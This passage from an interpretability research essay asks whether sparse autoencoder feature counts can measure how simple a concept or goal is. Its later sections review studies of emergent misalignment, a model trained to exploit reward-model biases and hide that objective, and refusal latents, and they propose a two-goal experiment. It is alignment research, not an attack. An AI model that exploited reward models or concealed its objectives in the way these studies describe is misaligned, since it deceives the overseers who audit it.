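The L1 autoencoder is the most stable, but it also explains the least variance, and an L1 penalty always encourages absorption, so its counts might be wrong in the same way every time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that most autoencoders have too low an L0, but within the TopK rows a higher L0 means less agreement between runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an extreme case in which, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with k = 64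 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256.

In the same paper, six statistics from a single dictionary predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, which is some help to researchers who can do only one training run. This score means the statistics would rank a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time. How often a latent was active had an AUROC of only 0.610 by itself.

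Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the archetypal autoencoder, a design known for its consistency, appeared to have an advantage only because its runs shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, began from the same seed, so agreement between two of them could partly reflect that shared seed.

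### A more consistent method

*Beyond SAEs*, the October 2026 paper with the 113-task probe evaluation, compares seven methods by how well their runs agree. It pairs latents one to one by decoder direction and calculates two scores. The direction score is the average cosine similarity within pairs. The activity score is the average correlation between the strengths of paired latents over many inputs. Either would be 1 if the runs agreed perfectly. These are the results for Pythia-160M with 3,072 latents and an L0 of about 32:

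| Method | Direction score | Activity score | Variance explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 84% |
| ConSDL | 0.88 | 0.81 | 88% |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.78 | 90% |
| BatchTopK | 0.83 | 0.78 | 91% |
| Matryoshka | 0.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| MP-SAE | 0.84 | 0.51 | 96% |
| iSAE | 0.84 | 0.45 | 89% |

ConSDL, the paper's own method, searches for the sparse set of strengths that best reconstructs each input's activation vector, without using an encoder. It then re-estimates those strengths without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. It also penalizes latents that are active together and have very similar directions.

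The L1 autoencoder scores slightly higher than ConSDL here, but about 8% of its latents are near-duplicates of others, compared with 0.2% for ConSDL. Duplicates can inflate a count without adding information. Across 36 settings on four networks, ConSDL averaged 0.84 for direction and 0.78 for activity, 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the other methods. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and nobody has yet tested it on a model with billions of parameters.

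Matryoshka training reduced the average count for a first letter from three to one, but it has the lowest direction score in the table. Evidently, a method that corrects one source of error in a count can make another worse.

High agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that the latents are right. In artificial data with known features, methods whose runs agreed usually recovered the features well, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activity. One exception was MP-SAE, which selects latents one at a time. With 12,288 features of very unequal frequency, its direction score was 0.60 between runs but only 0.19 against the true features.

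A more consistent method can also give different counts. In the image model CLIP, an L1 dictionary had a latent for beer bottles. Five ConSDL latents had directions close to that latent's but picked out narrower things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Counting by direction would give "beer bottle" a count of one with the L1 dictionary and five with ConSDL.

### Unstable latents and unstable counts

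Two training runs can give the same count for a concept even when their latents don't match. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a circle. One run covers the circle with three latents, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with three latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest latents from different runs are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and none of them match at a cutoff of 0.7, but the count is three in both runs. Counts can also differ when nearly all the latents match. Two dictionaries might agree on all but three of 16,384 latents, but if those three are all shades of blue that only the second run separated, the count for "blue" could be one in the first run and four in the second.

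Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that the first case is common. Latents that rarely reappeared were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space than stable ones, and that part was nearly the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real network has this cause.

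Unstable latents also mattered less to the network. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers compensated for their lower frequency by removing four times as many of them as of the stable latents. A causal count with a high threshold might therefore vary less between seeds than a count by label, which would include a latent for a rare spelling pattern if the label fit.

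Nobody seems to have measured how much the count for an individual concept varies across seeds in a real network. Zhang and colleagues, who devised N\*, come closest. For artificial data, they report the average N\* over concepts, with the standard deviation over ten seeds. This doesn't show how much each concept's count varies, because the average can stay steady while the count for "blue" rises and the count for "square" falls.

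Other evidence is indirect. In *Beyond SAEs*, TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 128 had a direction score of only 0.61, but their average probe scores matched across seeds to two decimal places, whether the probes used one latent or five. The best few latents were about equally informative even though the dictionaries differed. These scores are again averages, over 113 tasks, and the probes used a fixed number of latents, so they don't show how many a concept needs. Similarly, in *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, paired latents from different autoencoder seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how concentrated the causal effects were stayed stable across seeds of the network.

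In a test that more closely resembles counting, *Beyond SAEs* grouped the latents of one CLIP dictionary by similarity of direction, then assigned the latents of other runs to the nearest group. Group sizes had a rank correlation of 0.95 across runs for ConSDL, but 0.22 for Matryoshka. If the groups corresponded to concepts, the ranking of concepts by latent count would be almost the same across runs with ConSDL and close to arbitrary with Matryoshka.

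Even modest variation between seeds can reverse a close comparison. Suppose "blue" averages four latents over many seeds and "honesty" averages five, each with a standard deviation of one. If the counts vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 24% chance of ranking "blue" above "honesty". Averaging ten runs would reduce that to about 1%.

### Why two models need one dictionary

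Suppose "blue" has three latents in a dictionary for a small model and five in a dictionary for a larger one. Researchers can't compare the latents' directions, because each model has its own activation space. One might have 768 dimensions and the other 4,096. But they can run both models on the same text and compare where in the text the latents activate.

Using the same dictionary size for a small and a larger model doesn't make their counts comparable. The larger model probably represents more features, so if both dictionaries have 16,384 latents, it has fewer latents per feature. Its rarer shades of blue might have no latents at all, and it could get the lower count despite representing color in more detail. Using the same L0 can also skew the comparison, since an L0 that suits the small model may be too low for the larger one.

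*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs latents from separately trained dictionaries and measures how similar the two sets are as a whole. This can show that two models organize their features similarly, but not how many latents in one dictionary are equivalent to three in the other.

A crosscoder avoids the conversion by learning one dictionary for both models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of strengths. It then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own directions:

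x̂ᴬ = f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + … + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + … + cᴮ

A crosscoder latent is active at the same points in the text for both models but can have a different direction in each. The models don't need to be the same size. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to models with different numbers of dimensions, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies them to two five-layer models trained on the same text, one of which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

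A universal sparse autoencoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, and the feature strengths computed from one model's activations have to reconstruct the activations of all the others. A concept that only one model represents is hard to include, because the other models' activations don't reflect it.

A shared dictionary can also hide differences between models' counts. Suppose model A has one direction for "blue", while model B has separate directions for navy, sky blue and other blues. A crosscoder with three latents can reconstruct both models' activations by giving all three latents the same direction in A. The latent count is then three for both models, even though A has one distinct direction and B has three. A comparison would have to count distinct directions, or look for latents that only one model uses.

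### Latents that seem to belong to one model

To find such latents, researchers compare the lengths of a latent's two directions. If the length is a in a chat model and b in the base model from which developers made it, the usual measure is

Δ = ½(1 + (a − b)/max(a, b))

Δ is 1 if the base model's direction has zero length, 0 if the chat model's does, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. A latent with a Δ near 1 looks like something the model learned in fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a base model into a chat model.

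A latent with a Δ of 1 often isn't specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways an L1 penalty can produce a Δ of 1 for something both models represent. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its two lengths, a + b.

They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If the latent's own strength is 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the crosscoder minimizes

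(1 − a)² + (0.4 − b)² + (a + b)

The best values are a = 0.5 and b = 0. Giving the base model a short direction would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the model's error, so Δ is 1 even though the base model has the feature at 40% of the strength.

The second problem is latent decoupling: the crosscoder may split a feature that both models have into one "chat-only" and one "base-only" latent. The L1 penalty does not favor a shared latent over such a pair. A shared latent with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2, and so do two single-model latents of length 1 that are active on exactly the same inputs. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

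Their test for both problems, Latent Scaling, measures how well a latent from the chat model explains the base model's activations when it can be rescaled freely. It finds the multiplier that best fits the base activations and divides it by the best multiplier for the chat activations. In the example above, the ratio would be about 0.4, whereas a latent specific to the chat model would have a ratio near zero. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its error distinguishes the two problems, because decoupled features appear in the reconstruction and shrunken ones in the error.

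Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but most failed the test for being chat-only. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 had fewer, but most of those passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, and it limits the number of active latents, so splitting a shared feature in two uses two of the allowed latents instead of one.

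A causal experiment supported the correction. The researchers added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Among the top BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap for the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ did no better than the rest.

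Researchers could therefore count a concept's chat-specific latents with some confidence. The BatchTopK crosscoder had several refusal latents, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. But Minder and colleagues can't tell whether fine-tuning created such a latent or only changed when an existing feature is active, and the two possibilities would have very different implications for the concept's complexity.

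Crosscoders also have a bias in the other direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* points out that the standard objective favors shared latents, because a latent that reduces the error for both models lowers the loss more than one that helps only one of them. Real differences between two models' counts may therefore disappear. The problem is likely to be worst when the differences are few. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses this case with a version for models fine-tuned on a narrow task.

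### Counts in a network that has learned nothing

Some latents would appear even if the network had never been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then had a language model label a sample of latents and tested whether the labels predicted which tokens would activate each one. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were about as good as those for the trained models. They fell to near chance only when a token got a new random vector each time it occurred.

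This is probably because text is itself sparse, with each word appearing in only a few places, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Heap and colleagues found that most latents from random networks were simple, activating on one token or a handful at every layer, whereas latents from trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers.

A random network would therefore give many concepts a count above zero. "The word *blue*" might have a count of one, while "starts with S" might have a count in the hundreds, with one latent for each common S-word. This ranking would reflect how many words each concept covers, since the network hasn't learned anything about either concept. If counts from a trained network put a set of concepts in the same order as counts from a random one, they would be poor evidence of how training had shaped the trained network's representations.

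Later tests could distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, although the labels could still score highly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* found only a small similarity between dictionaries for random and trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a different control, randomizing parts of the autoencoder but not the network, so a count could pass either kind of test and fail the other.

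### What no latent explains

Every count leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the comparison on Pythia-160M, the unreconstructed share of the variance ranged from 4% to 16% across methods with about the same L0.

The missing part can strongly affect behavior. Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder's error term, the part of the chat model's activations that its latents didn't reconstruct. Over full responses, adding all the chat latents to the base model closed 59% of the gap, but substituting the chat model's error term closed slightly more. Over the first nine tokens, the latents did much better, closing 78%. A count of the latents behind "chat behavior" would therefore cover the opening of a response fairly well but miss much of what follows.

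Reconstruction error also limits comparisons. If one model's dictionary explains 95% of the variance and another's explains 80%, and "honesty" has three latents in the first and two in the second, the missing latent may be in the unexplained 20%. Researchers could check by training a probe for honesty on the error term alone, and if the probe does well, the count is incomplete.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

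Minder and colleagues come close to a fair setup for comparing two models, though they weren't counting latents per concept. Someone who wanted to compare a concept's count in two models, by a procedure fixed in advance, would need to meet several conditions:

1. The activations come from the same site: the same kind of activation, on the same text, at corresponding layers. This is easy for a base model and its chat version. A model with 12 layers and one with 32 have no exact correspondence, so the result should hold for several plausible pairs of layers.
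2. One dictionary covers both models, without an L1 penalty on the lengths of the directions. Any latent that seems to belong to only one model passes a test such as Latent Scaling.
3. L0 and reconstruction error are both similar for the two models. A crosscoder guarantees the first, because the models share their strengths, but not the second. With separate dictionaries of equal size, matching L0 usually leaves the errors unequal, so the researcher should compare the models once at equal L0 and once at equal error.
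4. The count is an average over several seeds with different starting weights, and the difference between models is large compared with the spread. More text is no substitute. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), which compared five autoencoders for a tiny story-writing model, the standard error from the choice of seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents.
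5. The same procedure, applied to randomly initialized versions of both networks, doesn't produce the same difference.
6. The difference has the same sign over a wide range of dictionary sizes.
7. The researcher reports how much of the concept a probe can read from the error term in each model. If that share is large in either one, the count is only a lower limit on the latents a fuller dictionary would need at the same level of detail.

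## What feature counts can say about goals

A comparison that met all of these conditions would show only that one concept takes more latents than another. The simplicity argument is about goals, and a goal involves more than the concept it refers to.

### Four things a count could describe

Consider a language model that tries to get high ratings from its reward model, a second network that scores its responses during training. A feature count could describe any of four things:

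| What the count describes | What this would be in the example |
|---|---|
| The concept the goal is about | Latents that are active when text mentions ratings or reward models |
| The pointer to that concept | Whatever makes high ratings the thing the model aims for |
| The machinery that pursues the goal | Predicting how possible responses would score and choosing between them |
| The resulting behavior | Flattery, unnecessary lists and anything else that earns a high score |

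Researchers usually count latents that represent a concept, because these are the easiest to recognize from the text that activates them. But a latent for "reward" or "deception" is at most evidence that the model represents the concept. A model needs to represent deception to summarize *Othello*, and an honest model may need to do so to avoid deceiving people. Two models could even have the same five latents for high ratings and opposite goals, if those latents make a response more likely in one model and less likely in the other. The difference would be in the weights that act on the latents, which the count does not include.

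The pointer may also take far fewer parameters than the concept. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith suggests that training could build a goal by repurposing the parameters that already represent its concept. The simplicity of a goal would then depend on how many extra parameters this repurposing takes, and the concepts that need the fewest may not be the simplest to represent.

If features are directions, there is a simple reason to expect the two costs to differ. Suppose that a network represents honesty with forty latents, and that a later layer reads honesty as a weighted sum of their strengths. Ignoring thresholds and constants, the strength of latent i is eᵢ · x, where eᵢ is the direction its encoder reads. The sum is then

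w₁(e₁ · x) + … + w₄₀(e₄₀ · x) = (w₁e₁ + … + w₄₀e₄₀) · x

The expression in brackets is a single list of n weights, where n is the number of dimensions. With 2,000 dimensions, connecting honesty to the choice of a response takes 2,000 weights, the same as for a concept with one latent. This shortcut fails if the thresholds matter, but researchers can check that with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe detects honesty accurately from the activations, the count of forty latents is no reason to expect that honesty needs more weights than a concept with one.

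The machinery behind a goal is mostly in the network's weights, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary describes the network's activations. Latents may show intermediate results, such as a predicted rating, but a long calculation and a short one can end by activating the same latent.

A model can act consistently with a goal without having any particular latents. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues attribute an objective to a model if the model acts consistently with that objective in many settings, including new ones. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally, so it also covers a goal that is spread over many separate habits and has no latent to count.

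### One latent for a giraffe

Even a correct feature count for a concept can miss most of what the network uses. In a thought experiment from an online discussion, a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and summarize it in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from these numbers.

An autoencoder trained on the drawing layers might well have one latent for giraffes and another for elephants, and a larger dictionary might add one for fat giraffes. But the drawing layers have no separate variable for giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if it had never seen one in training.

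Naming the giraffe latent in a dictionary of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits, while specifying the giraffe's fifty values at 7 bits each takes 350. The shorter description works only because the latent's direction already contains those values. Every animal with its own latent gets the same feature count, however many of its values are unusual.

A model could represent a goal in a similar way. Its choices might depend on fifty graded considerations, such as the user's mood, the risk of detection and how far ahead to plan. If one combination were common, a dictionary might have a single latent for it. Someone could label that latent "wants approval" and conclude that the goal was simple.

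The example exaggerates the problem because the network has only one task. A language model has many, so its autoencoder may not have a thousand latents available for animals. Fifty latents for attributes such as size and furriness might then reduce the loss more than latents for individual animals, and a giraffe would activate many of them. The giraffe's count could therefore be one or close to fifty, depending on what else the dictionary has to cover.

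### Ten latents for a misaligned persona

The best-known counts related to misaligned goals come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend crimes to people who ask how to make money. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looks for the latents responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

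Their dictionary had 2.1 million latents. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most. They then steered the original model with each latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. From these, they selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent responses at or below 10%.

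The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several others involved sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Subtracting the latents' directions from misaligned models made the models behave better, so the latents affect behavior.

The number ten depends on the selection rule. An eleventh latent might also have had some effect, and a stricter limit on incoherence could have changed the list. The increase in the toxic persona latent's activity was enough on its own to separate misaligned models from aligned ones perfectly. But no single latent reproduced the mixture of bad behaviors in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors.

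The latents also became more active before the behavior appeared. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona latent's activity rose substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the bad answers more likely. If so, the latents mostly describe concepts the model already had, and training only had to change how much it used them. Their reinforcement learning experiments fit this explanation. A reward is one number per response, which gives the model much less information than a full example of a bad answer, yet it was enough to cause broad misalignment. They infer that general misalignment may be easy to specify because the model already represents it. This is some evidence that a pointer can take little information to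 specify, but the evidence comes from how little information the training needed, and the number of latents doesn't add to it.

### Two latents for a hidden objective

Emergent misalignment is a pattern of behavior whose underlying goal, if any, is unknown. Marks and colleagues instead tried to give a model a particular goal. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and trained it to hide what it was doing. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

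The researchers looked for this objective inside the model using a dictionary of one million latents. They examined the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, since the model might store information about its own character there. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 latents were active on this token more than 90% of the time. Two of the 83 were about reward-model biases. They were active 96% and 91% of the time, so a 95% cutoff would have included only one of them.

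Those latents could have reflected only the topic of the documents. One team of auditors had found such a latent with a prompt about an AI model's concerning behaviors. Marks and colleagues later showed that a simple text search with the same prompt also found the documents, without using the audited model. But the latents were also active where text search failed, such as on a chocolate recipe or on the assistant token. This is better evidence that the model connected its behavior to what it had read about reward models.

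The causal evidence is harder to interpret. Steering with these latents often strongly affected whether the model exploited a bias, but for some biases the effect was in the wrong direction, and the researchers don't know why. Latents for the biases were clearer when the dictionary was trained without chat transcripts, even though the transcripts had made up only about 3% of the data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They inspected the 20 latents that were most active on the assistant token and singled out one that was active when the model added unnecessary decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, all among the biases. In the original model, the same latent was active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects. A count of one here doesn't mean the objective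 is simple, or even that the latent represents only the objective.

*43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* compared responses in which the same Llama model hid the objective with responses in which it admitted it. It found 43 latents that differed at a strict threshold for statistical significance and 54 at a looser one. These findings are correlational, and many of the latents may reflect wording, such as the phrase "As an AI language model".

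### From one latent to thousands for refusal

Refusal is easier to study because a model either declines a request or doesn't, but it is closer to a behavior than to a goal. A model might refuse to help build a bomb to prevent harm, to get high ratings, or out of habit.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, began with a single refusal by Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Fewer than 100 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. They amplified candidates from this group, found five that made the model refuse more often, and used the strongest for their main experiments. At the highest setting, amplifying that latent raised refusals of unsafe requests on one benchmark from 58% to 96%. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69% to 36%, although the model didn't refuse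 any of the questions. Either the latent does more than control refusal, or amplifying it so strongly disrupted other processing.

Two other studies used the same two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with different rules. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took the ten latents per layer most similar to a known refusal direction. They ranked these by estimated effect on refusal and kept the top 20, a number they chose by testing several settings. They did this separately for seven categories of harmful request, then counted the latents that appeared in all seven sets.

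Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for a set of latents for each of 861 harmful prompts and counted every latent that appeared in any of the sets. They then added latents that seemed to interact with those already found:

| Rule | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the top 20 for all seven categories | 7 | 10 |
| In the set for at least one prompt | 2,538 | 110 |
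| In the set for at least one prompt, plus interacting latents | 2,702 | 556 |

Refusal looks simpler in Gemma than in Llama by the first rule, but much more complex by the other two. This is partly because the first rule keeps only what the sets have in common, while the others add up everything that differs between prompts. The researchers also considered up to 200 latents per layer for Gemma, but found that changing even ten per layer made Llama's responses incoherent. Of Gemma's 2,538 latents, 1,656 were inactive on the prompts that had led to their selection. Some of these appeared to become active only after the researchers removed others, so they may be backups.

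A common behavior can also have no latent. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many about events after its training data ended. The model answered 402 incorrectly and refused to answer 147. Amplifying one latent made the model start a refusal in all 30 cases tested, but Kazei found no small set of latents for giving a confident wrong answer. Kazei's explanation is that the model attempts an answer by default and gets it wrong when it lacks the fact. A search for a goal's latents could fail in the same way.

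### Discovery is easier than measurement

In the audits, dictionaries were most useful for suggesting what to look for. *Position* argues that this is generally true. It distinguishes using sparse autoencoders to work with known concepts from using them to discover unknown ones, and finds that most of the disappointing results come from the first use.

On 113 classification tasks, classifiers that read latents did no better than those that read the original activations. In an evaluation with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than latents did, and prompting or fine-tuning worked better than latents for getting a model to mention a concept. *Position* offers a partial explanation: an autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information about the input than the original activations, and usually contains less.

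The successes include finding which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline, and which concepts a model represents while it does addition. In these cases nobody could specify the right concept in advance, so a long list of candidates was useful even if incomplete. *Position* acknowledges that results on known concepts are improving and doesn't claim that autoencoders are useless for them.

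To compare the complexity of honesty and reward by counting features, a researcher has to name both concepts first and then find every latent for each. A missing latent changes the count, but it matters little to an auditor who needs only one good clue. The toxic persona latent, for example, was a useful discovery whether or not the list of ten latents was complete.

### A test with two goals

None of these studies compares the counts for two goals in otherwise similar models. Marks and colleagues point out that a model could have learned the same 52 behaviors for some other reason, and a test would need to compare their model with one like that. One of their control models came fairly close. It received the same rewards but never read the documents about reward models, so it had less reason to connect the behaviors. But it also behaved differently from the main model. It exploited the 47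 rewarded biases less often, and its use of the other five rose by only 3 percentage points, from 17% to 20%, compared with 28 points in the main model.

Researchers could get a closer match by training two copies of one model on fictional documents that list the same preferences, such as a liking for short paragraphs. One copy's documents would say that users have these preferences, and the other's would say that reward models do. Researchers would then train both copies on identical responses that satisfy the preferences. If this worked, the first copy would aim to please users and the second to please reward models, but they would answer ordinary questions in the same way.

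The researchers could check that the goals differ by telling both copies about a new preference that only reward models have. The second copy should act on it and the first should not. Marks and colleagues used a similar check. The check works only if the copies have no reason to hide their goals, so the method would suit harmless goals better than scheming.

The researchers would count latents on ordinary questions, using the same dictionary for both copies and the original model, and repeat the count with several dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and seeds. For each goal, they would count the latents for its concept in the original model and, separately, the latents that appear or change their effects when the model acquires the goal. Training on the documents could also change some latents, so another pair of copies would be trained on the documents but not on the responses. The researchers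 would exclude any latents that also changed in these copies from the goal's count, because those changes would reflect knowledge of the preferences.

The simplicity argument also predicts which goal training will produce. To test this, researchers would give other copies both sets of documents and train them on the same responses, which fit either goal equally well. The new preference would then show which goal each copy had learned.

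One pair of goals would prove little, so the researchers would repeat the test with other pairs, such as pleasing doctors or pleasing teachers. If counts were irrelevant, the chance of their predicting the favored goal in at least nine of ten pairs would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The results would bear on the argument as follows:

| Result | Effect on the simplicity claim |
|---|---|
| Training usually chooses the goal that adds fewer latents, whichever dictionary the researchers use | Supports it |
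| Added latents give a stable ranking, but training doesn't favor the lower count | Weakens the claim that training prefers goals with fewer latents |
| Concepts have very different counts, but the goals add about the same number of latents | Weakens the claim that a more complex concept makes a more complex goal |
| The ranking changes with the dictionary, or the same difference appears in copies that only read the documents | Leaves it untouched |

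A positive result would still apply only to goals acquired in a short period of fine-tuning. Familiarity could also explain it. If the original model had been trained on much more text about users than about reward models, fine-tuning might favor pleasing users because the concept was familiar, and familiarity might also reduce the number of new latents. The pairs should therefore include some in which the more familiar concept has the higher count.

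### A measure without a dictionary

Some of this test can be done without counting latents. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a model to learn the same bad behavior. It measures the size of the parameter change each one requires by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A chat model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Getting a model that was bad only at medicine required adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. That model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

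The general solution fitted the medical training data better, usually with a smaller norm. This was true whether the researchers changed one layer by adding a fixed vector to its activations or by adding adapters (small sets of weights) of two different sizes. The general solution was also more robust to random noise. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

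"Give bad medical advice" turned out to be a larger change than "be bad at everything", although most people would probably call it smaller. One possible explanation is that the narrow model also has to classify each question as medical or not. A question about jaw pain, for instance, could be medical or dental, and a model that is uncertain which it is assigns less probability to the bad answer, which raises its loss.

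For the simplicity argument, the norm has an advantage over a latent count because it measures only the change from the original model, which excludes the complexity of concepts the model already has. It also doesn't require researchers to choose a dictionary or decide which latents belong to a concept. But the norm isn't a length in bits, and like the effect of an L1 penalty, it depends on the scale of the activations. The experiment also compares a broad behavior with a narrow one, and either behavior could serve several goals.

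Other work partly supports the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that stayed better aligned in general while reaching a similar or lower training loss. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that the smallest adapters caused the most general misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that these adapters had too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, and that using an existing misaligned persona took less capacity. Smaller models didn't show this pattern, so which solution takes less capacity may depend on the model as well as on adapter size.

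Superficial differences in the training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned again. A difference in norm between two goals could have a similarly trivial cause, so the two sets of training examples should match in length and style.
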